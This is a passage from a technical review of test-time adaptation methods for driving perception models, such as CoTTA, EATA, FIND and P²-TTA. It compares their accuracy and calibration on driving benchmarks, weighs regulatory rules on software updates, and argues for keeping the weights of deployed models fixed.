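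SAR looks for weights around which the entropy stays low in every direction, so that one bad update is less likely to degrade the model. This requires a second backward pass for each update. SAR also tracks the average entropy and returns to the source weights when that average falls below a set value, because extreme certainty is a sign of collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds terms that keep the network's internal features from collapsing.

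These measures target unstable updates, so they can miss a stable mistake. If the model labels trucks as cars with high confidence, small changes to its weights may leave the prediction the same and its entropy low. The reset to the source weights is unlikely to help either, because it happens only when average entropy falls to the level of a collapse, and trucks cover too few pixels to pull the average that low.

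For detectors, choosing a filter also means balancing wrong labels against missing ones, as in ST3D. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a camera detector to one foggy image at a time. It uses a low confidence threshold of 0.3 and, to limit the effect of the resulting wrong labels, weights each example in the loss by how well the student's box overlaps the teacher's pseudo-labeled one. A false box that both models predict therefore still gets a high weight. On Cityscapes images with synthetic fog, mean average precision rose from 56.1% to 57.6%, compared with 60.8% for a detector trained on labeled foggy images.

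### A threshold for each class in each image

A single threshold treats a faint pedestrian at night like a sunlit road. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, set a separate threshold for each class in each image. Their method, CoTICA, works as follows:

1. A mean teacher predicts a class for every pixel.
2. For each class $c$, the method sorts the confidences of the pixels with that prediction and finds the value $\phi_c$ that about the top 20% of them reach.
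3. It blends this value with a global threshold of 0.99 to get $\tau_c = 0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1\,\phi_c$.
4. Pixels that reach $\tau_c$ keep the teacher's direct prediction as their label. All others get the average of its predictions on 14 flipped and rescaled versions of the image.

Unlike EATA's filter, the last step gives uncertain pixels a different label instead of dropping them. The thresholds also vary less than the description suggests. If $\phi_c$ is 0.6 for pedestrians and 0.99 for road, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.99, and no threshold can fall below 0.89.

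CoTICA also gives more weight to classes the model is less confident about. It multiplies the loss for each class by $(1-\delta_c)^3$, where $\delta_c$ is the class's average confidence, smoothed over time. A class with an average confidence of 0.6 counts 64 times as much per pixel as one with 0.9. This counteracts the dominance of easy classes that Chen and colleagues described, but low-confidence classes are also likely to have the most wrong labels, and the factor gives those labels more weight too.

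On ACDC, Lee and colleagues cycled three times through fog, night, rain and snow without resetting the model. CoTICA reached an average mIoU of 62.9%, compared with 56.7% for the source model. The thresholds alone gave 62.4% and the class weights alone 61.3%. The full method helped less at night, when the source model made the most errors, than in fog. It raised mIoU from 40.3% to about 44% at night and from 69.1% to about 75% in fog. A global threshold of 0.99 worked best in the first cycle, but 0.7 and 0.8 did better in later ones, which Lee and colleagues could determine only by using true labels.

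### How far the weights move

Filters decide what enters an update, but a wrong prediction that passes can still change weights that the model needs elsewhere. EATA limits this damage with a penalty on moving away from the source weights $\theta^{S}$. Its full loss is

$$S(x)\,E(x;\theta) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{S})^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\omega_i$ measures how important weight $i$ is in the familiar conditions. To estimate $\omega_i$, EATA runs the source model on $Q$ unlabeled images from those conditions and takes its predictions $\hat y_q$ as labels. It then averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

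$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i^{S}}\,\ell_{\text{ce}}\bigl(f_{\theta^{S}}(x_q),\hat y_q\bigr)\right)^2.$$

This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information, is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the predictions on familiar images. The calculation happens once, before adaptation begins. Tan and colleagues used 2,000 images for ImageNet and only 20 for street scenes.

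The penalty pulls each weight back toward its source value, and the pull grows with distance. If the entropy loss keeps pushing weight $i$ with a constant gradient $g$, the weight settles at a distance of $|g|/(2\beta\omega_i)$ from its source value. The penalty therefore limits how far a repeated mistake can move an important weight, whereas a mean teacher only delays the effect. But a weight with an $\omega_i$ close to zero can still move far.

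In image classification, EATA kept its accuracy on clean photographs close to the source model's while it adapted to one corruption after another. For a vehicle, adapting to fog should therefore do little damage to perception once the fog clears. The penalty does not address mistakes the model makes in the fog, because $\omega_i$ contains no information about foggy images.

### CoTTA's averaged labels and random restoration

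Wang and colleagues, who introduced the continual setting, proposed a method for it called CoTTA. It updates all the weights, which gives it more room to adapt than Tent but also more ways to go wrong. Each step has four parts:

1. A mean teacher labels the current image. If the source model's confidence on the image is below a threshold, the method averages the teacher's predictions over many altered versions of it.
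2. The student takes a gradient step towards these labels.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
4. The method picks some of the student's weights at random and returns them to their source values.

With a random mask $M$ whose entries are 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the restoration is

$$W \leftarrow M \odot W^{S} + (1-M)\odot W,$$

where $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. If $p$ is 0.01, half of all weights return to their source values at least once within 69 steps. Old mistakes therefore fade from the student, and the teacher follows. Useful changes fade at the same rate, though, and a mistake that recurs in every frame is relearned as fast as before.

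Averaging labels may help less than the computation it requires would suggest. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compared averaging over 32 altered versions of each image with using a single one in image classification. Accuracy was nearly the same on two test sets, and the single version was 2 to 4 points better on a third. Averaging removes errors that depend on a particular crop or scale, but a hedge that resembles a pedestrian at every scale keeps its wrong label. The averaging also starts only when the source model's confidence is low, so an overconfident source model does not trigger it.

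The table compares the methods' mIoU (%) on ACDC, averaged over all cycles. The ten-cycle results are from Tan and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and colleagues.

| Method | From Cityscapes, ten cycles | From Cityscapes, three cycles | From GTA5, three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 37.7 |
| Tent | 52.7 | 55.7 | 37.1 |
| EATA | 57.0 | not tested | not tested |
| CoTTA | 58.4 | 58.6 | 35.8 |
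| CoTICA | not tested | 62.9 | 39.6 |

With a source model trained on real streets, CoTTA and EATA avoided Tent's losses, but EATA gained only 0.3 points over not adapting. With a source model trained on synthetic images, CoTTA lost almost 2 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its fixed threshold. Restoration is another likely reason, because it pulls the model back towards poor source weights.

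Protecting accuracy did not protect calibration when Tan and colleagues measured both on corrupted ImageNet photographs. With a vision transformer, every method was more accurate than the source model and worse calibrated:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| SAR | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| EATA | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| CoTTA | 50.5% | 27.6% |

With an older convolutional network, SAR lowered ECE from 12.6% to 10.3%, but EATA and CoTTA again raised it. Tan and colleagues attribute EATA's overconfidence to its loss, which still rewards certainty on every input that passes the filters, and they replaced that loss in a successor, EATA-C. These figures are from image classification and do not show how the same safeguards affect confidence in driving models.

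### Where the sensor has enough data

If a model is overconfident, its confidence is a poor guide to which predictions are reliable. In lidar, a method can instead use the number of points measured, because a nearby car returns hundreds of points and a distant one only a few. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (Jiang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to decide where in a scene a segmentation model should adapt.

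Their method projects each scan onto a grid of viewing directions and calculates an observability score for every occupied cell. It counts the points $h$ in the cell that lie at about the same distance $d$, since a mix of distances usually means the edge of an object. The measure of support is

$$s = \log h - \tfrac12 \log d,$$

leaving out small constants for numerical stability. A surface at 40 meters therefore needs twice as many points as one at 10 meters for the same value. The method subtracts the median over the whole scan, divides by the spread and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies this by a second number, which rises with the count of occupied cells nearby.

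Jiang and colleagues keep the main network frozen and add small modules that adjust its internal features during use. They first train these modules on labeled source data. The observability score $o$ scales both the adjustment in each cell and the cell's share of the loss. The training target comes from each class's average features over earlier frames, which discourages predictions from flickering between classes.

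The gate is less strict than the paper's title implies. The method counts each cell as its own neighbor, so even an isolated cell gets 0.67 for its surroundings, compared with 0.94 for a cell in the middle of a dense surface. It also compares each cell's support with the median of its scan, so a cell with typical support always gets a first factor of 0.5. In heavy snow, when most of the scan is poor, the score still ranks the cells but does not switch adaptation off.

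Jiang and colleagues tested transfer between nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, a version of the KITTI scans with a class label for every point. The table gives mIoU in percent and the time to adapt to one frame on an Nvidia A100 data-center chip.

| Method | SemanticKITTI to nuScenes | nuScenes to SemanticKITTI | Share of weights updated | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 32.0 | 37.4 | none | none |
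| Tent | 30.6 | 38.1 | 100% | 0.37 s |
| HGL, an earlier lidar method | 34.5 | 45.1 | 100% | 0.55 s |
| Observability-limited method | 35.1 | 46.7 | 0.72% | 0.03 s |

The score accounts for only part of this gain, perhaps a small part. In an ablation where training and test data came from the same dataset, the full method raised mIoU by 1.0 points on SemanticKITTI and 1.2 on nuScenes, of which adding the score to the modules contributed 0.3 and 0.4. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation for transfer between datasets, where poor pseudo-labels should matter more.

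The score limits errors that come from sparse data, but not errors on densely scanned objects, such as a hedge ten meters away that the model mistakes for a person. It also reduces how much the model learns from distant pedestrians, on whom a model trained with a different lidar may need the most correction.

### Combining saved versions of a detector

A model's weights keep changing during adaptation, and the latest version is not necessarily the best. Two methods for lidar detectors, MOS and CodeMerge, therefore save copies of the weights from different moments, called checkpoints, and combine them. MOS selects earlier checkpoints that suit the current data. Combining checkpoints can cancel errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they all inherited from the source model, such as a wrong estimate of car length.

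Li, Hu and Duan (2026), in *FIND*, compared MOS with other methods and with their own, which limits the signal instead of the model's state. FIND takes the points inside each predicted box, links neighboring points into a graph and splits the shape into frequencies. Low frequencies describe the overall form of a car, and high ones describe details such as wheels. Two copies of the detector then process the scan:

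- One copy receives mainly the points that belong to stable frequency bands, where the energy varies little from object to object. Its boxes become the pseudo-labels.
- The other copy receives the points with random amounts of the unstable components added or subtracted, and trains to produce the same boxes.

Li and colleagues chose this measure of stability because the bands that varied most within one dataset also tended to differ most between datasets. The detector can therefore estimate which bands are unreliable without source data during use, although it needs some source statistics to set the first filter. Because the method builds its graphs inside predicted boxes, it skips objects that the detector misses and processes a hedge reported as a car in the same way as a real car.

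The next table gives average precision for cars, in percent. Corrupted KITTI has eight kinds of simulated damage at the heaviest level, including fog, rain, snow, motion blur and missing laser beams. Li and colleagues measured the times on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | KITTI to corrupted KITTI | Waymo to corrupted KITTI | Time per scan |
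|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 13.8 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 14.4 | not reported |
| Tent | 19.3 | 34.6 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 88 ms |
| CoTTA | 47.6 | 35.3 | 55.7 | 26.4 | 179 ms |
| MOS | 51.1 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 3,088 ms |
| FIND | 54.7 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 34.0 | 194 ms |

When adapted from Waymo to KITTI, MOS and FIND reached about the same accuracy as ST3D (61.8%) and ST3D++ (65.6%), which trained offline for many rounds with the same type of detector. This weakens the argument that lidar detectors need offline self-training. But as with ST3D, much of the gain probably comes from better-fitting boxes. When Li and colleagues compared boxes only from above, ignoring height, the source model scored 65.6% and FIND 82.4%, a gain of 17 points instead of the 40 measured with height included.

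The gains were much smaller when a detector trained on KITTI was tested on corrupted KITTI data, which isolates the effect of the damage. MOS added 2.5 points and FIND 4.7. Under simulated snow, average precision rose from 59.3% to 62.7% with MOS and 64.9% with FIND. The largest gain came when some laser echoes were missing, where FIND raised average precision from 27.5% to 38.5%. Neither method fell below the source model under any of the eight corruptions, while Tent fell below it under three.

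A lidar that turns ten times a second delivers a scan every 100 milliseconds. MOS took about 3 seconds per scan, and FIND took almost twice the time available, both on hardware that draws far more power than a typical vehicle computer. Both methods also processed scans in batches of eight. To keep up, a vehicle could adapt on only some of its scans, but these results do not show how much accuracy it would lose.

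### Testing each update against the vehicle's motion

The safeguards described so far never check a prediction against an independent measurement of whether it was right. A vehicle's own movement is one such measurement. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which updates to keep. Their method, P²-TTA, applies to end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into a planned path within one network.

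The method adapts the scales and shifts of selected normalization layers by minimizing a joint loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\bigl(q_i(\theta)\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl\|\hat p(\theta) - p^{\text{obs}}\bigr\|^2.$$

The sum is the average entropy of the model's $N$ perception outputs $q_i$, as in Tent. In the other term, $\hat p(\theta)$ is the position that the model, given the previous frame, predicts for the present moment, and $p^{\text{obs}}$ is where the vehicle actually is. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 by default. Each frame then goes through four steps:

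1. An optimizer proposes new weights from the gradient of the joint loss.
2. The method clips every weight to within 0.005 of a reference, which is a running average of past weights.
3. It replans from the previous frame with both the old and the clipped weights. It keeps the new ones only if their predicted position is closer to the observed one, and otherwise restores the old weights.
4. It moves the reference one fifth of the way towards the weights it has kept.

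The clipping limits how fast the weights can drift, but not how far. The reference can move by up to 0.001 per frame, so after 35 frames a weight could be 0.035 from where the reference started, seven times the clipping radius. The method has no equivalent of EATA's penalty, which permanently ties the weights to the source model.

Fang and colleagues tested the adaptation method P²-TTA on six driving models, using nuScenes images with severe simulated camera noise. The method updated an average of 0.11% of the weights and took 19.9 milliseconds per frame on a data-center chip. On average, it recovered 36.4% of the trajectory accuracy lost relative to clean images and reversed 30.0% of the increase in the collision rate. The trajectory average depends heavily on one model, which recovered 94.8% of a loss of only about 2 centimeters. The other five recovered 24.7% on average.

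For UniAD, a widely used driving model, the average distance between planned and recorded positions was 0.94 meters with clean images, 1.38 with noise and 1.25 after adaptation. The collision rate was 0.29%, 0.95% and 0.72% in the same conditions. Most of the increase in both measures therefore remained after adaptation.

An ablation on UniAD shows why the method uses both losses and the test. The table gives the recovered share of each loss.

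| Version | Trajectory accuracy | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss only, with clipping and test | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion loss only, with clipping and test | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both losses, without clipping or test | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Both losses, with clipping but no test | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Adapting with the motion loss alone brought the planned path closer to the recorded one but led to slightly more collisions than no adaptation, so agreement with past motion is not a reliable measure of safety. The full loss also failed to reduce collisions without the test on each update.

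Fang and colleagues also compared older safeguards on a driving task, which is rarely done. They gave every method the same joint loss on UniAD. SAR recovered 15.8% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 10.5% of the increase in collisions. This was almost the same as Tent, so SAR's filter and flat-minimum search added nearly nothing. The corresponding figures were 2.5% and 19.8% for CoTTA, and 13.5% and 31.8% for EATA, which came close to P²-TTA on collisions. When Tent, EATA and SAR used only their original entropy loss, the best figures were 9.1% and 16.7%. Adding the motion signal to existing methods thus accounted for a good part of the improvement.

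The signal's quality depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates its position. With motion blur and moderate position errors (a standard deviation of 1 meter and 2 degrees), P²-TTA recovered 57.5% of UniAD's lost trajectory accuracy, but it recovered none with errors of 4 meters and 10 degrees. The test is also a weak check on the detection of objects that do not affect the path. If an update makes the model miss a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the predicted position may stay the same, and the method may keep the update. Fang and colleagues measured neither detection accuracy nor calibration.

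In the main experiments, the vehicle's motion came from recordings of human drivers, whose choices did not depend on the model. The motion loss therefore compared the model's plan with competent driving. When the vehicle follows the model's plans, its observed position depends partly on the model's earlier decisions. If the model planned a bad path and the vehicle followed it accurately, the motion loss would be low.

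Fang and colleagues ran five models on ten routes with camera noise, in a simulation where the model's plan controls the car. The overall driving score improved with adaptation for all five. One model had collisions on four routes instead of seven, while another still had them on eight. If they had tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one with the best adapted score, so these results are probably too favorable.

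The recorded tests also leave out long drives. P²-TTA returned to the source weights at the start of every nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds. Within a scene, recovery generally grew as adaptation continued, and the safeguards prevented some temporary losses. In one stretch of five frames, the full method recovered 25.8% of the original loss, while a model without clipping and the test increased that loss by 27.5%. Fang and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a vehicle should start, pause or resume adapting.

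## The case for keeping deployed weights fixed

Filters, penalties and tests against the vehicle's motion make a bad update less likely, but the vehicle still drives with weights that nobody has tested. Developers gather safety evidence by testing a specific set of weights in simulation, on labeled recordings and on the road. Each unlabeled update changes those weights, so the earlier evidence may no longer apply, and the vehicle has no labels to test the new weights against.

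### How far test results carry over

A model that adapts after every frame at 30 frames per second goes through 108,000 versions in an hour. Most versions differ little from the one before, but small changes can add up, and some methods collapse on long streams. Tent changes only the normalization layers, yet it made BEVFormer much less accurate in tests by Liao and colleagues.

An update can also disrupt software that has not changed. Suppose a tracker ignores boxes that score below 0.5, because tests showed that too many of them were false. If adaptation raises every logit by 0.5, boxes that used to score 0.38 now pass. The detector's average precision stays the same, because it depends only on the order in which the boxes are ranked, and that order has not changed.

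If cars adapt their weights as they drive, two cars that start the day with the same weights and drive through different streets have different detectors by evening. Investigators can then reproduce a fault only if the car recorded its weights at the time. With fixed weights, the whole fleet shares each fault, which is worse while it lasts, but the developer can reproduce the fault, correct it once and test the correction.

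A vehicle could carry some labeled recordings and test each update on them. This would catch a loss of accuracy in the old conditions but not in the new ones, for which the vehicle has no labels.

### Approval and software updates

Where UN vehicle regulations apply, an authority certifies that each type of vehicle meets them, which is called type approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates and the manufacturer's system for managing them. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says its objective is that a vehicle's software complies with the type approval and continues to do so. Each system's approved software configuration has an identification number. The software company itemis explains in *UNECE R156* that the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions belong to each number, and must assess whether each update affects the approval. If perception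 weights count as part of that software, the manufacturer would have to assess every change to them, or 30 changes per second for a car that updates its weights on every frame at 30 frames per second.

According to a document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new validation, verification and assessment, and then a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. Carmakers took a similar position in 2022. In a UN discussion that touched on online learning, their international association, OICA, agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

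The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a guidance document on AI in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. It is hard to tell whether a small update during use would count as significant, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect on detection, and measuring that effect requires labels.

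The forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force as a binding regulation. The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July and will consider it adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A safety case for a model that trains itself would have to cover every version the model might become. Evidence that the same method helps in some conditions and does harm in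 others gives weak support for such an argument.

Regulators may still change how they treat updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's processes, including validation, change control and monitoring, so that each model update would not need a new approval. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the proposal among the papers for a UN meeting on AI. The proposal would make frequent updates easier, but validation would remain one of the regulated processes, and a vehicle that adapts between two frames has no time for it. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group on automated driving expects to submit final drafts of further amendments by January 2029.

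ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, its scope covers unsafe vehicle behavior that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements, such as a trained model. The scope neither permits nor forbids training during use.

### Updates on K-Radar, with and without labels

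Tian, Nayan and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence from driving data that updates without labels can lower detection accuracy. They saw this in preliminary experiments for *KROMA*, when they tried existing adaptation methods on K-Radar. They attribute it to poor pseudo-labels under large shifts, but they give no figures for these experiments, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Their own method, KROMA, adapts with true labels. It works on a detector that fuses camera, lidar and radar:

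1. A small frozen network recognizes the weather, road type and lighting. KROMA accepts a change of conditions only after it has persisted for several frames.
2. If this combination has occurred before, KROMA loads the version of the detector that it saved then. Otherwise, it tests all saved versions on labeled frames and starts from the one with the lowest loss.
3. It trains corrections to the fusion module and the detection head for this combination only. The shared weights stay frozen.
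4. At intervals, it compares the newest version with earlier ones on reserved labeled frames and saves the most accurate.

With $\Delta$ for the corrections and $\Delta^{(0)}$ for their starting values, the training loss is

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{current}} + \beta L_{\text{replay}}}{1+\beta} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\bigl\|\Delta - \Delta^{(0)}\bigr\|^2 .$$

The replay term is the loss on an earlier frame from the same conditions. The last term limits how far the weights move, as EATA's penalty does.

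Tian and colleagues trained the source detector on one K-Radar sequence, recorded in a city at night in normal weather, and then adapted it to nine others in five random orders. They also gave true labels to the competing methods. The table shows average precision in percent at the end of the stream, with a required overlap of 0.5.

| Method | Original conditions | Nine new conditions |
|---|---|---|
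| Source model | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| CodeMerge | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| MOS | 16.0 | 28.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 28.3 | 39.9 |
| BECoTTA | 50.9 | 22.2 |
| KROMA | 50.3 | 48.4 |

MOS nearly doubled the detector's average precision in the new conditions but cut it by two thirds in the original ones. The detector had forgotten what it learned before. Wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain the loss, because the labels were correct. KROMA avoids this loss by keeping the original version of the detector.

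The order of the conditions mattered too. Across the five orders, the result for MOS in the original conditions had a standard deviation of 20 points. Two cars that drove through the same weather in different orders could therefore end up with very different detectors, even with perfect labels.

KROMA had its largest advantage on a city street in heavy snow, where it averaged 54% over two overlap thresholds, compared with 18% for the next best method. In an alleyway by day, it had the lowest score of all eight methods, 22%. In another test, the stream returned to each set of conditions twice. KROMA lost no accuracy between visits, while MOS lost 7.5 and then 11.4 points.

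KROMA needs true 3D boxes for training, for choosing a starting version and for deciding what to save, but a moving car has no way to get them. Annotators could label the car's recordings later, but the result would be an ordinary software update rather than adaptation in use.

A more practical option may be to store a separate fixed model for each set of conditions and have the vehicle only switch between them. A developer could train these models on labeled recordings and test each one before release. In one ablation, Tian and colleagues trained and stored separate models without KROMA's measures for preserving knowledge. Average precision over all conditions and both thresholds was 57.7%, compared with 61.1% for the full method. The network that recognizes the conditions would then become critical to safety, because a wrong choice could load a model for rain on a snowy road.

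### Repairing sensor features before fusion

A developer can also leave the detector as it is and train small modules to correct its internal features. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, do this for detectors that combine camera and lidar. Fog or snow can degrade both sensors while they remain connected, and the fusion stage then takes in the damaged features as if they were normal. Their method, Boundary Feature Repair, inserts a module just before the fusion stage reads the features. For camera features $C$, it computes

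$$C' = C + \gamma \odot R(C),$$

where $R$ is a small network of three convolutions and $\gamma$ holds one scale per channel. The scales start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. For lidar, the module builds alternative versions of the features and adds a weighted part of their difference from the originals.

The modules train offline on labeled data with simulated damage, using the detector's normal loss. All other weights stay frozen, and no weights change during use. The repaired detector is a new model, but there is only one, so the developer can test it before release.

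Thai and colleagues tested it on KITTI data corrupted with 20 kinds of simulated damage at five strengths. The table gives the Focals Conv-F detector's average precision for cars, in percent.

| Condition | Frozen detector | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 73.7 | 77.0 |

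The modules added 3.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 43.5 milliseconds. The gains in snow, rain and fog are large, but they may be smaller in real weather because the modules were trained on simulated damage. RoboFusion-L, a separate detector designed for robustness, averaged 81.7%, which suggests that a repair module does not replace robust training.

On nuScenes, the benefit was much smaller. With the MoME detector, mean average precision rose from 62.2% to 63.2% under simulated damage but fell from 71.2% to 70.7% on clean data. Precision improved for only 11 of the 21 kinds of damage, and not for rain or fog. The method also cannot replace a failed sensor. When the lidar signal disappeared completely, precision fell from 42.4% to 42.1%. Thai and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the scores of the recovered boxes are reliable.

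### Correcting a frozen classifier's outputs

GAIN, a method for image classification, leaves the whole network frozen and changes only its output probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not Every Correction Helps* that earlier images can help classify the current one but may mislead once conditions have changed, so GAIN estimates for each image whether a correction is likely to help.

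It keeps a running average of the features of each class, which starts at the source model's own values. For a new image, it computes a proposal $\hat q$, in which a class is more probable the closer its average lies to the image's features. It then mixes the proposal with the source model's prediction $s$:

$$p_k^{(\lambda)} = \frac{s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\,\hat q_k^{\,\lambda}}{\sum_j s_j^{\,1-\lambda}\,\hat q_j^{\,\lambda}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

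At $\lambda=0$ the source prediction stands, and at $\lambda=1$ the proposal replaces it. To choose $\lambda$, GAIN computes a more cautious estimate $\bar q$, which allows for the uncertainty in the class averages, and maximizes the expected gain

$$J(\lambda) = \sum_k \bar q_k \log\frac{p_k^{(\lambda)}}{s_k}.$$

Suppose the source model gives "truck" a probability of 0.4 and "car" 0.6, while the proposal gives "truck" 0.8. If the cautious estimate for "truck" is 0.7, the best $\lambda$ is 0.70 and the final probability is 0.7. If the cautious estimate is 0.3, any move towards the proposal would be a loss, so $\lambda$ is zero and the source prediction stays the same.

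Zhang and colleagues tested GAIN on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption in sequence, without resets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| Tent | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| CoTTA | 45.2% | 7.5% |
| SAR | 54.4% | 9.1% |
| Proposal always accepted | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| GAIN | 61.9% | 6.0% |

GAIN raised accuracy by almost 18 points while ECE rose by only 0.6 points. The effect on calibration varied with the corruption, with ECE falling from 17.4% to 5.4% in fog but rising from 2.3% to 4.9% in snow. Over ten repetitions of the whole sequence, accuracy stayed above 61% and ECE remained around 6.5%. The method needs no gradients and ran about 16 times as fast as CoTTA.

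These results come from image classification, and Zhang and colleagues leave other prediction tasks to future work. Batch size would also be a problem in driving. ECE was 11.4% with one image at a time and fell to 6.3% only with batches of 16. Sixteen consecutive frames from a car might help less than 16 unrelated photographs.

GAIN also has only some of the benefits of fixed weights. Its class averages change with every batch, so the same image can get different predictions at different times, whereas Boundary Feature Repair always gives the same output for the same input. GAIN's estimate of the gain depends on these averages, which depend on its own earlier predictions, and there are no labels to check the estimate against.

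### A fixed model in untested conditions

Supporters of adaptation reply that when the weather changes, the safety evidence stops applying even if the weights stay fixed. On K-Radar, the unadapted detector's average precision fell from 50.3% in its original conditions to 15.6% in the new ones. Part of that drop came from boxes at the wrong height. When Tian and colleagues compared the boxes only from above, precision fell less, from 66.4% to 42.9%. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that unadapted detectors' confidence also becomes less reliable under simulated corruption.

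A developer who keeps the weights fixed can instead restrict where and when the vehicle drives itself. A United Kingdom paper for the UN working group on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives leaving the intended operating conditions as one reason for a vehicle to enter a mitigated risk condition, such as a safe stop. This approach works only if the vehicle can detect that it has left those conditions. A detector that remains confident in fog while missing half the cars gives no warning. The restrictions also make a fleet less useful if its vehicles have to stop whenever it rains.

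The developer can keep the weights on the vehicle fixed and still self-train the model offline, then release the result as an approved update. Testing the model before release on a few hundred labeled frames from the new conditions might reveal a drop in performance like PointRCNN's on pedestrians, whereas a vehicle that trains itself would keep using the worse detector.

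## Is an adapted model better or worse calibrated?

Adaptation can improve or worsen a model's calibration. In tests on driving images, self-trained segmentation models were better calibrated than their source models, but test-time adaptation worsened calibration in most tests on image classification.

### Confidence and accuracy rise together

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $c$ its average confidence. Its overall overconfidence is $o = c - a$, so adaptation changes it by

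$$\Delta o = \Delta c - \Delta a .$$

Successful adaptation usually raises both accuracy and confidence, but calibration can improve or worsen. Suppose a source model has an accuracy of 0.60 and an average confidence of 0.80, so it is overconfident by 0.20. If adaptation raises its accuracy to 0.75 and its confidence to 0.90, its overconfidence falls to 0.15. If accuracy rises only to 0.65 and confidence still rises to 0.90, its overconfidence grows to 0.25.

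If the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals $c - a$, so the same arithmetic applies. If it is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, ECE is larger than $|c - a|$.

Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate:

$$o \le 1 - a .$$

The effect of adaptation on calibration depends partly on how overconfident the source model is. A source model with 50% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90 is overconfident by 0.40. If adaptation raises its accuracy to 65%, its overconfidence can be at most 0.35, even if it becomes certain of every prediction. A source model with the same accuracy but a mean confidence of 0.55 is overconfident by only 0.05, and the same adaptation could increase that to 0.35. Better accuracy can therefore improve calibration more in a badly overconfident model than in a well-calibrated one, which has more room to get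 worse.

### Self-trained segmentation models

The most extensive measurements on driving data come from Li and colleagues, who developed DA-Cal to correct the confidence of self-trained models and measured the uncorrected models for comparison. They tested DACS, DAFormer, MIC and a newer method, DiDA, on three changes of conditions: GTA5 to Cityscapes, SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, and Cityscapes to ACDC. GTA5 and SYNTHIA contain synthetic images, and ACDC contains images taken in bad weather and darkness.

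The table gives the ECE of the source model, the adapted model and a model trained on true labels from the target domain. Li and colleagues averaged ECE over classes.

| Change of conditions | Method | Source model | Adapted model | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.294 | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| | DAFormer | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| | MIC | 0.181 | 0.104 | 0.059 |
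| | DiDA | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.093 |
| | DAFormer | 0.271 | 0.187 | 0.063 |
| | MIC | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.059 |
| | DiDA | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.059 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DACS | 0.443 | 0.325 | 0.184 |
| | DAFormer | 0.327 | 0.228 | 0.126 |
| | MIC | 0.258 | 0.189 | 0.088 |
| | DiDA | 0.258 | 0.176 | 0.088 |

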